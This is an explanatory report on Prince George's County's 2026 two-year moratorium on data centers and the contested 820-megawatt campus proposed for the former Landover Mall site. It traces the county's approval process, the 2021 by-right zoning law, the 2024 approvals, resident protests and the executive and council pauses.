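# Prince George's County's two-year data center moratorium and the Landover Mall campus

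## Data centers and how Prince George's County approves building

On July 7, 2026, the County Council of Prince George's County, Maryland, voted to stop processing new data centers for two years. Inside Climate News, in *Maryland County Adopts a Two-year Moratorium on Data Center Development*, called it the longest such pause in the state. A proposal for a $5 billion, 820-megawatt data center campus on the site of the former Landover Mall had drawn protests from residents and led to the vote.

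### What a data center is

A data center is a building that houses computer servers, with the power supply and cooling they need. The servers store and process the data behind websites, bank transfers, video calls and most other things people do online. They run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so cooling is a large part of the design. Operators usually keep diesel generators on site in case the grid fails. The cooling fans and generators make most of a data center's noise.

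Developers size a data center by the most power it can draw at once, measured in megawatts. A megawatt is one million watts. It is a rate of electricity use, so a building that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average across the year, so a megawatt matches the average draw of roughly 800 homes. Landover's 820 megawatts would match the average draw of about 650,000 homes if the campus ran at its maximum all the time.

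AI has made data centers larger and increased their power use. Companies train an AI model by running thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months, and they then need more chips to answer users' requests. One chip can draw a kilowatt or more, several times what an ordinary server processor draws. Because the chips exchange data constantly during training, operators pack them close together. A cabinet of ordinary servers might draw five to ten kilowatts, while a cabinet of recent AI hardware can draw more than a hundred. A company that wants tens of thousands of these chips in one place needs a site that can get very large amounts of power, sometimes hundreds of megawatts.

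"Hyperscale" is the industry's word for the largest data centers, but each law that uses the word sets its own threshold. The definition of "data center" also varies by law. When neighboring Montgomery County passed its own pause in July 2026, its council counted a building or group of buildings as a data center only if its electricity demand was at least 25 megawatts, according to The Banner (2026), a Maryland news outlet. Prince George's County's 2026 moratorium applies to "qualified data centers", a category in the county's zoning law that the Prince George's County Council (2021) took up in bill CB-001-2021.

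### The county and its neighbors

Prince George's County borders Washington, D.C., to the east. It had more than 950,000 residents in 2022, about 16 percent of Maryland's population, according to *Streamlining the Development Review Process in Prince George's County* (Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a white paper four graduate students wrote for the county's Planning Department. Most residents are Black. The median household income is higher than the country's but lower than the Washington region's. County leaders have long wanted more commercial property to tax.

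Loudoun County, Virginia, on the other side of Washington, already has a large cluster of data centers. *Qualified Data Centers in Prince George's County* (2025), a report by the Prince George's County Data Center Task Force, repeats an estimate from Loudoun County's website that these data centers process more than 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to check, but the cluster is clearly enormous. Prince George's County has nothing comparable. Inside Climate News reported that when the county's council chair, Krystal Oriadha, complained in July 2026 about the effect of hyperscale data centers on residents' electricity rates, she was referring to those in "neighboring jurisdictions".

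### Who decides what

The County Council is the county's legislature and writes its land-use laws. When it handles zoning and planning matters, it sits as the District Council. In that role, Hoffman and colleagues explain, it decides rezonings, adopts the long-range plans for each area and hears appeals from Planning Board decisions.

That last power is limited. In *County Council of Prince George's County v. FCW Justice, Inc* (2018), a Maryland appeals court considered a site plan that the developer had to submit as a condition of an earlier approval. The court held that the Planning Board has primary authority over such a plan. The council may review the Board's decision as an appeals body would, but it may not decide the case afresh.

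The separately elected County Executive runs the county's departments. The Executive does not decide zoning cases but can give orders to the staff who process permits. In September 2025, County Executive Aisha Braveboy told permitting staff to stop handling data center applications for the rest of the year, as The BayNet reported in *Prince George's County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate* (2025).

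The Prince George's County Planning Board, whose members are appointed, makes most decisions about individual projects. The Board is part of the Maryland-National Capital Park and Planning Commission, an agency the state set up to oversee land use in Montgomery and Prince George's Counties. The Planning Department, the Board's professional staff, studies each application and recommends a decision.

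Construction needs permits from the Department of Permitting, Inspections and Enforcement (DPIE), which is part of the county's executive branch. Cities and towns inside the county add some checks, mostly on building codes. Laurel is the only one with full authority over its own zoning.

### From land to building

County law requires developers to take five steps in order: zoning, subdivision, site plan, final plat and permits. Hoffman and colleagues put the average time from first application to the start of construction at about three and a half years.

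**Zoning** determines what an owner may build and where. The Zoning Ordinance contains the rules, and the zoning map shows which rules apply to each piece of land. The county's current ordinance took effect on April 1, 2022, but developers could choose to apply under the old one until March 31, 2026. An owner whose zone forbids a use can ask for a rezoning. A zoning hearing examiner appointed by the council then takes evidence in public, and the council decides.

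The second step is the **preliminary plan of subdivision**, which shows how the developer will divide or combine the land into lots and how roads and utilities will serve them. Reviewers also check woodland, stormwater and access. The Board cannot approve the plan unless public facilities are adequate or the government has scheduled them, according to the Prince George's County Council's guide *Subdivision Process*. The guide lists roads, schools, police, fire and rescue, water and sewers, but not electricity, which data centers need most.

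On paper, the public has a real chance to comment at this stage. For a major plan, the current rules require the developer to meet with neighbors before applying. The developer must then post signs on the site and send letters 30 days before the Planning Board's hearing, according to the Prince George's County Planning Department's *Preliminary Plan (PPS)*. The letters go to nearby owners, registered civic associations and every municipality within a mile. (The Planning Director can decide minor plans with only a sign and ten days' notice.) Anyone who wants to speak must sign up by noon on the Tuesday before the Board's Thursday meeting, according to an agenda of the Prince George's County Planning Board (2025).

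The task force's report is inconsistent about this hearing. One page says that data center projects go through subdivision without public hearings, and another says that the subdivision rules "may require" one. The Planning Department's instructions support the second statement for major plans. The complaint behind the first is still understandable, because the hearing concerns lots, roads and public facilities, while the zoning has already settled whether a data center is allowed in the neighborhood at all.

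Most large projects next need a **detailed site plan**, which shows the exact position and design of the buildings, streets, parking, landscaping and grading. The review covers matters such as buffers, lighting, views and sometimes architecture, so residents can argue about what they will see and hear from their homes. The Planning Board must hold a public hearing, and any interested person may speak. According to the Prince George's County Council's guide *Development Review*, a party to the case can then appeal to the District Council, or the council can call up the case on its own initiative. The council then holds another hearing and can affirm, reverse or change the decision.

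Qualified data centers are exempt from site plan review in most zones. Because ordinary subdivision decisions cannot be appealed to the District Council, the exemption removes the usual way for a single project to reach elected officials.

The **final plat** is the legal drawing of the new lots, which the county files in its land records. Hoffman and colleagues list a Planning Board hearing among the stages, but the council's subdivision guide says the law does not require one. The difference matters little because the Board takes up the plat at a regular meeting, and staff check only that it matches the plan the Board has already approved.

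**Permits** are the last step. A grading permit lets the developer reshape the ground, and a building permit lets construction begin. DPIE approves both, according to *The DPIE Development Permitting Process*. Hoffman and colleagues list no public hearing at this stage. The review is a technical check against codes and earlier approvals, and opponents have few places left to object.

### By right and by special exception

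A use is "by right" when the zoning ordinance allows it in a zone without a discretionary decision by elected officials. The project must still meet the written standards, but if it does, officials cannot reject it because they or their constituents dislike it.

Prince George's County treats qualified data centers this way in many zones. The task force lists heavy industrial land, general commercial land, several kinds of town center, and rural residential and agricultural areas. In the rural residential zone, a data center needs at least 25 acres, and the developer must mail information to a wide set of people 30 days before applying. In the agricultural zone, a data center needs 125 acres and a site next to a 500-megawatt power facility, and it is not exempt from site plans. The ordinance also keeps data centers away from major transit centers.

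A special exception is permission that the county grants case by case, after a public hearing, for a use that might or might not suit its surroundings. The developer must meet with neighbors and submit a site plan. The Planning Board makes a recommendation, and a zoning hearing examiner decides. The Prince George's County Planning Department expects the process to take eight to ten months, according to *Special Exception (SPE)*. At the hearing, residents who register as persons of record can testify and cross-examine witnesses, according to the Prince George's County Council's *Office of the Zoning Hearing Examiner*.

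A serious argument for by-right approval is that every extra review delays the developer and adds interest on loans, and an unpredictable review can send the project to another county. In May 2026, two months before the moratorium, Hoffman and colleagues recommended that Prince George's County expand by-right uses for lower-impact development and keep closer oversight of complex projects. Their advice drew heavily on people in the building industry, including a session with more than 40 developers, attorneys, engineers and government officials, so it is better evidence of what frustrates applicants than of what neighbors want. The by-right recommendation also may not extend to a hyperscale campus, which is hard to describe as low-impact.

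The opposing argument concerns notice and consent. According to the task force, residents often learned of data center projects only after the county had approved them. Loudoun County, which has far more experience with the industry, came to a similar view. It allowed data centers by right in many areas until March 2025, when its Board of Supervisors ended by-right approval throughout the county and began requiring a special exception.

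### Moratoriums and bans

A moratorium is a temporary stop on accepting, reviewing or approving a kind of development. It doesn't change the zoning ordinance, so the old rules apply again when it ends unless the council has replaced them. Governments usually adopt a moratorium to give themselves time to write new rules. Worcester County (2026), on Maryland's Atlantic coast, imposed a 12-month moratorium in July 2026 so that its staff could write zoning rules for data centers, and its commissioners can lift it early.

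The Prince George's moratorium resolution covers two of the five approval steps: preliminary plans of subdivision, and building and grading permits, according to the summary in the Prince George's County Council's *Meeting* (2026). The council cited environmental concerns and the need for more research into long-term effects, AFRO American Newspapers reported in *Prince George's County Council passes two-year moratorium on data center development* (2026).

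A ban changes the zoning to prohibit data centers in some or all zones. It has no end date, so a developer can only wait for a future council to repeal it. A county can pursue both a moratorium and a ban. In July 2026, the Montgomery County Council was considering moratorium bills and also told its staff to draft a zoning amendment that would prohibit hyperscale data centers in every zone (Montgomery County Council, 2026). In Prince George's County, Oriadha sponsored the moratorium although she wanted a full ban. She told Inside Climate News that two years was what the council could agree on.

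## The Landover Mall campus and how it was approved

The Planning Board approved the Landover campus in March 2024, more than two years before the council voted for the moratorium. The council had no vote on the project because it had given up its role in such decisions in 2021, when it added data centers to the zoning rules.

### The site before the data center

The land lies just inside the Capital Beltway, the highway that circles Washington, on the north side of Landover Road. Lerner Enterprises, the real estate company of the family that owns the Washington Nationals baseball team, opened Landover Mall there in 1972. The mall closed in 2002 and was demolished in 2006. Sears owned its part of the land and stayed until 2014, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics.

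At various times Lerner proposed replacing the mall with a hospital or with a complex of offices, hotel rooms, homes and shops, but it built neither. In 2018 it put the land up for sale and advertised it as a possible data center site, three years before the county's zoning had a category for data centers.

The next hope for the site was a new FBI headquarters. The FBI had wanted to leave its building in downtown Washington for about 15 years, and Landover was one of three candidates, along with a parking lot in Greenbelt, also in Prince George's County, and federal land in Springfield, Virginia. In case Landover lost, Lerner filed an early application for a qualified data center in August 2023, according to the conservation group Nature Forward (2026). The government chose Greenbelt that November. Lerner then applied for a preliminary plan of subdivision, according to Data Center Dynamics'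 *Lerner files to develop 4 million sq ft data center campus*.

Lerner had already turned the site of one unbuilt mall into a data center site. In Gainesville, Virginia, a Lerner affiliate owned about 103 acres that Prince William County had rezoned for a regional mall in 1997. The county's supervisors later approved data centers there, according to The Land Lawyers' *Prince William County Approves Lerner's Data Center Development* (2022), a law firm's announcement. Nature Forward reports that Lerner sold the property to the technology company NTT Data in 2022 for $257.4 million, or about $2.5 million an acre. Lerner owns no other data centers. It could also sell the Landover site, where an approved plan has value even if Lerner never builds anything.

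The Landover site has far more neighbors than a typical industrial park. Apartment complexes, grocery stores, a park and a children's hospital surround it, and the Washington Commanders' football stadium is close by. About 26,000 people live in Landover. Nature Forward puts the population at 64 percent Black and 27 percent Hispanic, with a median household income of around $70,000, compared with $102,000 for the state.

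Few of these neighbors wanted the land to stay empty. Shayla Adams-Stafford, who represents the area on the council, said her constituents had watched the site become blighted and wanted "meaningful development", according to The Daily Record's *Data centers spark 'fight for the soul' of a mostly Black MD county*.

### What Lerner proposed

Lerner calls the project Brightseat Tech Park, after the road that runs past it. The applicant is Brightseat Associates LLC, an affiliate of two developers, Lerner and The Tower Companies. The plan is for five buildings with 4.1 million square feet of floor space on about 87 acres.

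The best-known figures for the campus come from an October 2024 email from Jaclyn Cohen of Lerner to Washington Business Journal reporter Dan Brendel, reported in *$5B Data Center Campus on Former Landover Mall Footprint Could Break Ground*. Cohen wrote that the campus could draw up to 820 megawatts and would take about $5 billion in investment, and that construction would start in 2026 or 2027. Brendel called it the county's largest data center project to date.

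The floor space is larger than the 87-acre site, which covers about 3.8 million square feet. Roads, parking, drainage and electrical equipment will also take up part of the land, so the buildings will need several stories. *Data Center Daze*, Cahill's article in a county lifestyle magazine, compared the site to 71 football fields, which is correct for the floor space, but the land would hold about 66.

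Lerner first estimated that the campus would need about 100 megawatts for each of its five buildings, or 500 in all, according to Nature Forward. In a 2024 presentation, it raised the total to 820 megawatts. That is exactly 200 watts per square foot across the campus's 4.1 million square feet. Such a round number looks like a planner's rule of thumb, and it may not reflect any particular customer's equipment.

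The $5 billion is also a rough number. It is about $6 million per megawatt, while recent industry estimates for a finished data center without servers are usually above $10 million. Lerner's figure may therefore leave out part of the construction as well as the computers, which its tenants would normally buy.

Lerner does not appear to have announced a tenant, which developers usually do once one of this size has signed. THINK Intelligence Briefing (2026), a consultancy's newsletter, reported in March 2026 that no hyperscale company had signed a lease. The newsletter is weak evidence, but it is the only source that addresses the question directly.

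Lerner also does not appear to have announced a power connection, which county land-use approval does not provide. Maryland Tech Council's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), an industry group's chart of the usual steps, lists the utility's requirements separately from the local government's. In November 2024, after Lerner had all its subdivision approvals, Washington radio station WTOP's *Why Prince George's Co. voted against data centers* reported that unspecified infrastructure problems at the mall site "might make that cost prohibitive". The 820 megawatts are therefore a maximum that Lerner hopes to reach, and no utility has publicly promised to deliver them.

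### How much electricity that is

If the campus drew its full 820 megawatts all year, it would use about 7.2 terawatt-hours of electricity. Maryland uses roughly 60 terawatt-hours a year, so the campus would increase the state's use by around 12 percent.

The Daily Record carried a Washington Post report that the campus would use enough electricity for 656,000 homes "at any given time". Dividing 820 megawatts by 656,000 gives 1.25 kilowatts per home, or about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which is about average for an American household. "At any given time" is less accurate, because homes draw much more than their average on a hot afternoon and much less at night. During a heat wave, 820 megawatts would not supply 656,000 homes.

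At full load, the campus would use as much electricity as 656,000 homes. Prince George's County has roughly 350,000 households, based on more than 950,000 residents and a little under three people per household, so the campus would use nearly twice as much electricity as all of them together.

Data centers seldom run at their maximum, because operators keep some capacity in reserve and tenants fill the buildings gradually. If the finished campus averaged 70 percent of its maximum, it would use about 5 terawatt-hours a year. That is still as much electricity as about 460,000 homes use, well above the number of homes in the county. Even the 500 megawatts Lerner first estimated would, at full load, equal the use of 400,000 homes.

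### The 2021 law

Council bill CB-001-2021 created the category of qualified data centers and made them a by-right use in a range of zones. It also exempted them from two reviews, the detailed site plan and the conceptual site plan, which is an earlier and more general drawing of how a project would fit its site. Both reviews required public hearings under the zoning ordinance of the time, according to the Prince George's County Data Center Task Force. The subdivision step remained. The exemption from the detailed site plan was still in force in July 2026, although the council had introduced a bill in March to repeal it, according to Nature Forward.

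Council members presented CB-001-2021 on January 12, 2021, and sent it to committee, where they amended it in February, according to Prince George's County Council's *Progress of Legislation (Council Bill)* (2021). The council held its public hearing and passed the bill on March 16. The bill took effect immediately, according to Prince George's County Council's *Enacted Bills* (2021). All eleven members sponsored it. Two of them, Thomas Dernoga and Calvin Hawkins, had also proposed a separate data center bill, CB-003-2021, which never left committee.

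The council met its duty to notify the public, but few people would have seen the notices. It ran two in newspapers, on March 4 and March 11, for a hearing at 11:30 on a Tuesday morning. The hearing was online because of the pandemic, and speakers had to register by three o'clock the day before, according to Prince George's County Council's *Notice of Public Hearings* (2021). The notice named the zones and described the permission as applying "under certain circumstances", but did not mention site plans. One person signed up to speak against the bill, The Daily Record reported, and some residents sent letters.

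Supporters wanted the county to compete with places that approved data centers faster. David Iannucci, who then ran the county's Economic Development Corporation, told a committee in February 2021 that he would be happy with one data center a year for five years. His example was a $500 million project, a tenth of what the Landover campus would cost.

The zoning law set no upper limit on size. Nature Forward traces the law's word "qualified" to Maryland's tax code, which grants a sales tax exemption to a data center whose owner invests at least $5 million in equipment ($2 million in some areas) and creates at least five jobs. These minimums are meant to keep trivial projects from claiming the tax break. They don't distinguish a modest server building from a hyperscale campus, and the zoning law treated both as the same use.

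County leaders have since turned against the law. Cahill reports that Aisha Braveboy, who became County Executive in 2025, has called it a mistake.

### What the 2022 ordinance changed

The council passed the legislation behind the 2022 zoning ordinance in October 2018, according to a Maryland court opinion, so data centers were not the reason for it. The new ordinance still allowed qualified data centers by right and exempted most of them from the detailed site plan. Because it renamed and merged many zones, the 2021 and 2022 lists do not match exactly. The table groups the zones by type of land, using the council's notices for 2021 and the task force's report for 2022.

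| Type of land | Zones opened by CB-001-2021 | Zones in the 2022 ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Rural and residential | Rural Residential; Residential Suburban Development | Residential, Rural (25 acres or more); Agriculture and Preservation (125 acres or more) |
| Commercial | Commercial Office; Commercial Shopping Center | Commercial, General and Office |
| Town centers and mixed use | Major Activity Center; Mixed Use-Transportation Oriented | Neighborhood Activity Center; Town Activity Center (core, edge and planned development) |
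| Employment and industrial | Employment and Industrial Area; the industrial zones | Industrial, Employment (including planned development); Industrial, Heavy |

A data center on commercial land or in a town center does not have to meet the 25-acre minimum. The standards for a by-right data center cover height, lot coverage, landscaping, fencing, parking and noise, and each main façade needs at least two design features from an approved list. The task force considered these standards stricter than those in many other places. But county staff can check them against drawings without a hearing, and none of them limits how much electricity a data center may use.

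The ordinance also excludes data centers from some areas, including most neighborhood centers and part of a corridor between U.S. Route 1 and the Washington border. It defines these areas by boundaries in the county's long-range General Plan rather than by a fixed distance. The council can redraw the boundaries only after a public hearing.

No published account of the project appears to establish which ordinance governed Landover. Lerner applied in 2023 and 2024, when the new ordinance was in force but developers could still choose the old one. The new ordinance would have applied unless Lerner chose the old one. The answer makes little difference to the public's chance to speak, because both ordinances exempted a data center on this site from the detailed site plan.

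Whether Lerner's approval came under the old ordinance could matter in a later dispute over the developer's rights. The county's transition rules protect approvals made under that ordinance when a developer carries them into the new one. Under the rule, as quoted in a Maryland court opinion, buildings and uses approved that way are "deemed legal and conforming". An approval under the old ordinance would therefore give Lerner one more argument that later restrictions do not apply to it.

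### The approvals of 2024

The county's permitting department, DPIE, gave Lerner its first approval sometime between July 2023 and March 2024. It approved a site development concept for the campus, an early engineering plan that deals mainly with drainage. The department's *DPIE Issues Notable Permits* lists the 4.1-million-square-foot project under "Flex/Warehouse", near the entry for an Amazon warehouse in Bowie.

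The Planning Board approved the project in March 2024. AFRO American Newspapers reporter Megan Sayles noted that the decision did not need the council's approval. Landover's preliminary plan took about seven months from the first filing in August 2023, compared with the usual 12 to 18 months in the Maryland Tech Council's chart. The project had no site plan, which would usually have added another six to nine months.

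Nature Forward probably overstates the case when it writes that the Board approved the campus "quietly", with no notice and no opportunity for public comment. A plan of this size would ordinarily have required signs on the site, mailed letters and a hearing. At least one outside group also knew of the case. The Coalition for Smarter Growth, which campaigns for walkable development near transit, supported the project in its *Testimony* to the Board's chair, Peter Shapiro. The group argued that a data center would put a long-vacant, already paved site to use without taking up land near a Metro station.

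The county could have followed every notice rule without notifying most of the people who lived nearby. Many of the site's neighbors live in apartment complexes, and renters would not have received a letter. Landover is also unincorporated, so it had no town government to receive one for them. Residents might have seen the signs, but a sign about a subdivision plan on an empty lot is easy to overlook.

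The hearing could settle little of what the coalition requested. The coalition asked for smaller-looking buildings along Landover Road, perhaps with shops at street level, but those are questions for a detailed site plan, which the 2021 law had removed. It also asked the county to ensure that ratepayers would not pay for power system upgrades, but electricity is not among the public facilities the Board considers in a subdivision case. Its requests for slower traffic, narrower crossings and space for walking and cycling fit the Board's review much better.

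Lerner obtained approval of the final plat on October 16, 2024. The plat only had to match the plan from March, so the public had almost no grounds to contest it. Brendel's article, which gave the figures of 820 megawatts and $5 billion, appeared the same month. Broad opposition formed only in mid-2025, around a petition that gathered more than 20,000 signatures.

After the final plat, Lerner needed only permits to begin building. Adams-Stafford told The Daily Record that Lerner had not applied for any more by the end of 2025. The lack of a known tenant may explain the delay just as well as the protests do.

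### The bill that would have removed the last hearing

While Lerner was completing its approvals, Angela Alsobrooks, then County Executive and now a U.S. senator, sent the council a bill to shorten the process further. The bill, CB-052-2024, would have exempted data centers from the preliminary plan of subdivision as well, so a by-right project could have gone ahead without any Planning Board hearing on its merits. It would not have affected Landover, which already had its preliminary plan.

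The bill advanced with little attention until the last day of the council's session in November 2024, when several residents came to object. Janet Gingold of the Prince George's County Sierra Club told the council that the bill would eliminate "the only remaining opportunity" for the Planning Board and the public to examine a data center. She was right about most zones because of the 2021 exemptions.

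Angie Rodgers, a county economic development official, answered that data centers would not appear "on every available parcel". The county was looking mainly at land near a power plant in Brandywine and at the Konterra area of Laurel. WTOP's report on the meeting described a Landover data center as something people had discussed. The county had approved the final plat about a month earlier.

Supporters of the bill pointed to the budget deficit and to the tax revenue Loudoun County collects from its data centers. Council member Wala Blegay replied that Loudoun's revenue came from nearly 200 data centers. A majority agreed with Blegay that the county needed a different approach, and the council voted to hold the bill.

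The council had not yet turned against the industry when it voted. Jolene Ivey, then the council chair, said that the council would "need to pass this bill eventually". Before it did, she wanted to know that data centers could get power without burdening homeowners. She also wanted the public to help choose where data centers could be built, using an overlay zone, which adds special rules to the ordinary zoning in a mapped area. Ivey had represented the Landover area and supported making approval easier, but a year after the vote she told The Daily Record that the mall site "should not have a data center".

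The council did not take up the bill again in its next session. In April 2025 it created the task force to study what rules the county should have instead.

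## The 2025 protests and the county's first pause

The council created its data center task force on April 15, 2025. Two months later, Landover resident Taylor Frazier McCollum started the petition that made the mall site the subject of a countywide dispute. Some reports get this order wrong. The Banner wrote in July 2026 that the county commissioned the task force after residents expressed outrage about the Landover proposal. Sayles wrote that County Executive Aisha Braveboy established the task force through an executive order in September 2025.

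Council members introduced the resolution *Qualified Data Center Task Force* (Prince George's County Council, 2025) on February 18, 2025, and it does not mention Landover. The task force first met on May 14. Residents had already objected to data centers in general, most visibly in November 2024, when they spoke against a bill to speed up approvals, but the campaign against the Landover campus came later.

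### The petition

Frazier McCollum had not been deeply involved in local politics. According to NPR's *An unexpected activist emerged to help block a $5 billion data center* (2026), she and her young daughter lost their apartment in 2024 after her employer, a waxing center, cut wages. They were living in her grandfather's home, less than a mile from the mall site, when she heard about the project.

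She started the petition on June 21, 2025, eight months after Lerner got its last subdivision approval. Few people in Landover had probably seen Brendel's earlier article about the plans in a business newspaper.

In the petition, *Stop Data Center at Former Landover Mall Site* (Frazier McCollum, 2025), she objected mainly to how the county had made the decision. She wrote that the county had given final approval without adequately informing residents or consulting them about noise, heat, light, property values and the strain on local infrastructure. She asked Lerner and the county to halt construction plans and talk to residents. She did not ask for a ban and described data centers as "necessary in a digital age".

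The petition had about 100 signatures after two months, according to *'I'm doing it for our collective future'* (2026) in Black Explosion, a University of Maryland student publication. Frazier McCollum then posted it on Instagram, and more than 20,000 people signed within two weeks, according to SBYBiz's *Battles Over Data Centers Intensify in the State House*. Dated counts from the time fit that account. Frazier McCollum's *Next steps in the fight!* (2025) counted 12,705 signatures on September 7, and The Diamondback (2025), another student newspaper, reported more than 20,000 on September 18.

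Signatures came in much more slowly after that. The total passed 21,000 by mid-December, approached 24,000 in July 2026 and passed 25,000 by November 2026. About four-fifths of the signatures therefore came in a few weeks around the start of September 2025.

People from anywhere could sign the petition, so the total does not show how many of Landover's 26,000 residents opposed the campus. Two of the three comments featured on the petition's page came from Severn and Waldorf, which are outside the county. Before the Instagram post, residents had protested over energy use, electric bills and the environment at the council's three July meetings, according to Capital News Service's *PG County data center pause underscores local concerns about widespread impacts* (2025).

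### The rally of September 10

Frazier McCollum asked supporters to gather at noon on Wednesday, September 10, outside the task force's meeting in Largo. The Party for Socialism and Liberation provided signs and a speaker. Eugene Puryear of the ANSWER Coalition, an antiwar group, also spoke.

Reporters disagreed about the size of the crowd. FOX 5's *Prince George's County residents protest proposed data center* reported at least 300 protesters, while The Washington Informer and WTOP's *Dozens rally in Prince George's County against data center project* (2025) described dozens. It was raining, and many protesters went inside to watch the meeting, so the reporters may have counted at different times. The higher estimate of 300 is plausible.

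The task force had no power over the project and could only recommend rules to the council. Landover was not on its agenda, and the public could not testify. Some protesters seem to have misunderstood this. Puryear told The Washington Informer that if the task force approved the site, he hoped it would work out conditions with the community.

Several council members, who could vote on the county's laws, sided with the protesters. Shayla Adams-Stafford, whose district includes the site, told the crowd that the owner had left the site in "intentional blight" and promised to fight the project. Krystal Oriadha apologized at the meeting for the county's earlier leaders, saying, "We know that you were wronged." Wala Blegay, who sat on the task force, said she would introduce a moratorium the following week.

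### The two pauses of September 2025

Braveboy acted first, signing Executive Order 42-2025 on Friday, September 12, and announcing it on Monday, September 15, according to The BayNet. Commercial Observer's *Lawmakers Pause Data Center Development in Maryland County* and The Diamondback reported that she signed it on Monday. The BayNet gave the order's number and quoted from it, so the Friday date is probably right.

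The order required the county's permitting department, DPIE, to stop accepting, considering or processing permit applications for qualified data centers until December 31. On September 16 the council unanimously adopted its own resolution, CR-098-2025. That pause was to last 180 days or until the council passed new data center legislation, whichever came first, according to *Prince George's Pauses Data Center Approvals Amid Policy Review* (2025), an article on Conduit Street, the Maryland Association of Counties' blog.

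The resolution stopped the Planning Department from handling preliminary plans of subdivision that included a data center. Accounts differ on whether it also stopped permits. Conduit Street reported that it did. In a Prince George's County Council bulletin to constituents, *County Council Adopts a Resolution to Pause Permits for new Data Centers* (2025), Adams-Stafford first describes a pause on building and grading permits, but her list of what the resolution does includes a pause on subdivision plans and not on permits.

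By then the Landover project needed only permits, so a pause on subdivision plans could not affect it. Braveboy's order could affect it, but the order blocked a step that Lerner had not yet tried to take.

Both measures left Lerner's approvals and the zoning law unchanged, including the law's exemption from site plans, and neither committed the council to any particular new rule. Braveboy still supported data centers "in the right locations", according to WTOP's *Amid uproar, Prince George's County putting new data center development on pause* (2025). Blegay told WTOP that three large projects, including Landover, were going through the county's process and that she expected lawsuits.

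It is unclear how much the protests influenced the pause. Blegay said the council had begun discussing a delay in June, before the issue became prominent, but could not vote until it returned from its summer break. Her concern, which was not specific to Landover, was that developers might rush to get approvals before the task force finished, making its work pointless. Frazier McCollum gave the public more credit, telling Sayles, "If we weren't watching, they wouldn't have paused anything."

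The dates support part of each account. The petition had few signatures in June, so it probably did not start the council's discussion. But Braveboy signed her order two days after the rally. The same day, Blegay, Oriadha and colleagues (2025), in *Council Members Issue Joint Statement Supporting Temporary Pause of Data Centers*, cited what residents had told them about Landover. The council might well have passed some pause anyway, but the protests made it politically difficult to wait or vote no.

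### The October meeting

The pause did not satisfy the campaign. On October 25, about 300 people went to a sports complex in Landover for a county meeting about data centers, according to Streetcar Suburbs, a local news publisher. PSL and other opponents held a press conference outside beforehand.

Kerley, a resident who opposed the project, described the meeting in *The Landover Data Center Fight*. The organizers had planned a workshop, so they seated people at tables with large sheets of paper and asked them to list their concerns and something that might reduce each one. They also asked each table to list the benefits of a data center on another sheet, and Kerley's table wrote "no benefits". Many residents wanted to speak to the whole room, and they objected that the exercise assumed the county would allow data centers.

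Oriadha and Blegay defended the format as a way to hear from everyone, not just the 20 or so people willing to stand up and talk. After an argument, they agreed to do the table exercise first and then open the floor. The dispute and the organizers' explanation took up the first hour of the two-hour meeting.

Only one speaker, Darron Witten, supported data centers. He had worked in them for 15 years and said that newer generators did not pollute, and people in the audience booed. The meeting showed how strongly attendees felt, but it was weak evidence of what the rest of the county thought.

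Several speakers called the project environmental racism, a term for polluting facilities ending up disproportionately in communities of color. One resident, Donna Oriowo, asked why wealthy developers did not build data centers near their own homes. Lerner has controlled much of the site since the 1970s, so it may have chosen Landover because it already owned the land. Even if so, the residents' objection is also about who would have to live beside the campus.

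### Who joined and what they wanted

The campaign called itself No Landover Data Center, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL) was among its main organizers. By 2026 its supporters included neighborhood associations, student groups, Greenpeace and local members of Indivisible, a progressive network, according to Nature Forward (2026). Staci Hartwell, an environmental activist who sat on the task force and chaired the county's NAACP chapter, also became a prominent ally.

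The campaign's demands grew over time. The petition had asked for a halt and a conversation. No Landover Data's *Information for Community Businesses and Organizations*, a letter for businesses and organizations to sign, demanded that the county cancel the project. By January 2026, *Upcoming Opportunities to Talk to County Leadership* (Frazier McCollum, 2026) was calling for a permanent countywide ban on hyperscale data centers. In April, *NO AI DATA CENTERS* (Frazier McCollum, 2026) extended the demand to all AI data centers.

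The sign-on letter based its case on air pollution, noise, electricity and water use, the small number of permanent jobs, and doubts about tax revenue. Its water figure for a hyperscale data center, up to 5 million gallons a day, is a maximum for large data centers in general. The Landover campus could use far less, depending on its cooling system.

The letter also placed Landover in the worst tenth of Maryland communities for combined environmental burdens. But Nature Forward, which also opposes the project, checked Maryland's environmental screening tool in June 2026 and found that it did not classify the site's census tract as overburdened. The residential tract immediately to the west scored 69.6, and scores rose farther west, near old industrial land and mining operations. Landover as a whole could still rank badly even if some areas around the mall do not.

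Other groups were more willing to accept data centers under some conditions. Thirty community organizations and leaders wrote to the council on November 24, 2025, in *County Data Center Task Force Report and Critical Next Steps* (Barnett, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). The organizations included the county's Sierra Club, watershed groups, many civic associations and PSL. They asked the council to keep the pause until independent experts had compared several possibilities, including small data centers of 1 to 15 megawatts, and until the county was ready to enforce protective laws. They said they were not advocating any particular outcome.

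Lerner did not answer the protesters in the press. WTOP asked the company for comment in September 2025 and got no response, and FOX 5's *Prince George's County lawmakers halting data center development* reported that the station had asked repeatedly. Lerner also did not respond to *Data centers spark 'fight for the soul'*, a Washington Post story that The Daily Record carried in January 2026. The company may have seen little reason to argue in public about a project that already had its main approvals.

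### The extensions of 2026

Braveboy extended the permit hold at least three times. The table lists these extensions with the council's separate pause.

| Measure | Date | What it paused | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 42-2025 | Signed September 12, 2025 | Permit applications | December 31, 2025 |
| Council resolution CR-098-2025 | Adopted September 16, 2025 | Subdivision plans; some accounts add permits | About March 15, 2026 |
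| Executive Order 1-2026 | Signed January 23, 2026 | Permit applications | April 30, 2026 |
| Further extension by Braveboy | May 2026, according to Nature Forward | Permit applications | June 30, 2026 |
| Executive Order 15-2026 | Signed June 29, 2026 | Permit applications | September 30, 2026, according to The Banner |

Braveboy first extended the hold more than three weeks after it had expired. In Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 1* (2026), she dated the extension from December 31, but the order took effect on January 23. She wrote that the council needed more time to study the task force's report, which it was due to discuss on January 27.

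The council's resolution lasted only until mid-March, and the council does not appear to have renewed it before July. *Maryland Moratoria* (mjbommar, 2026), an independent dataset, lists it as expired while Braveboy's permit hold continued. Her order applied to DPIE's staff but not to the Planning Department, so for almost four months a developer could apparently have filed a new subdivision plan for a data center. Blegay had wanted to prevent a rush of such filings, but no developer is known to have tried it.

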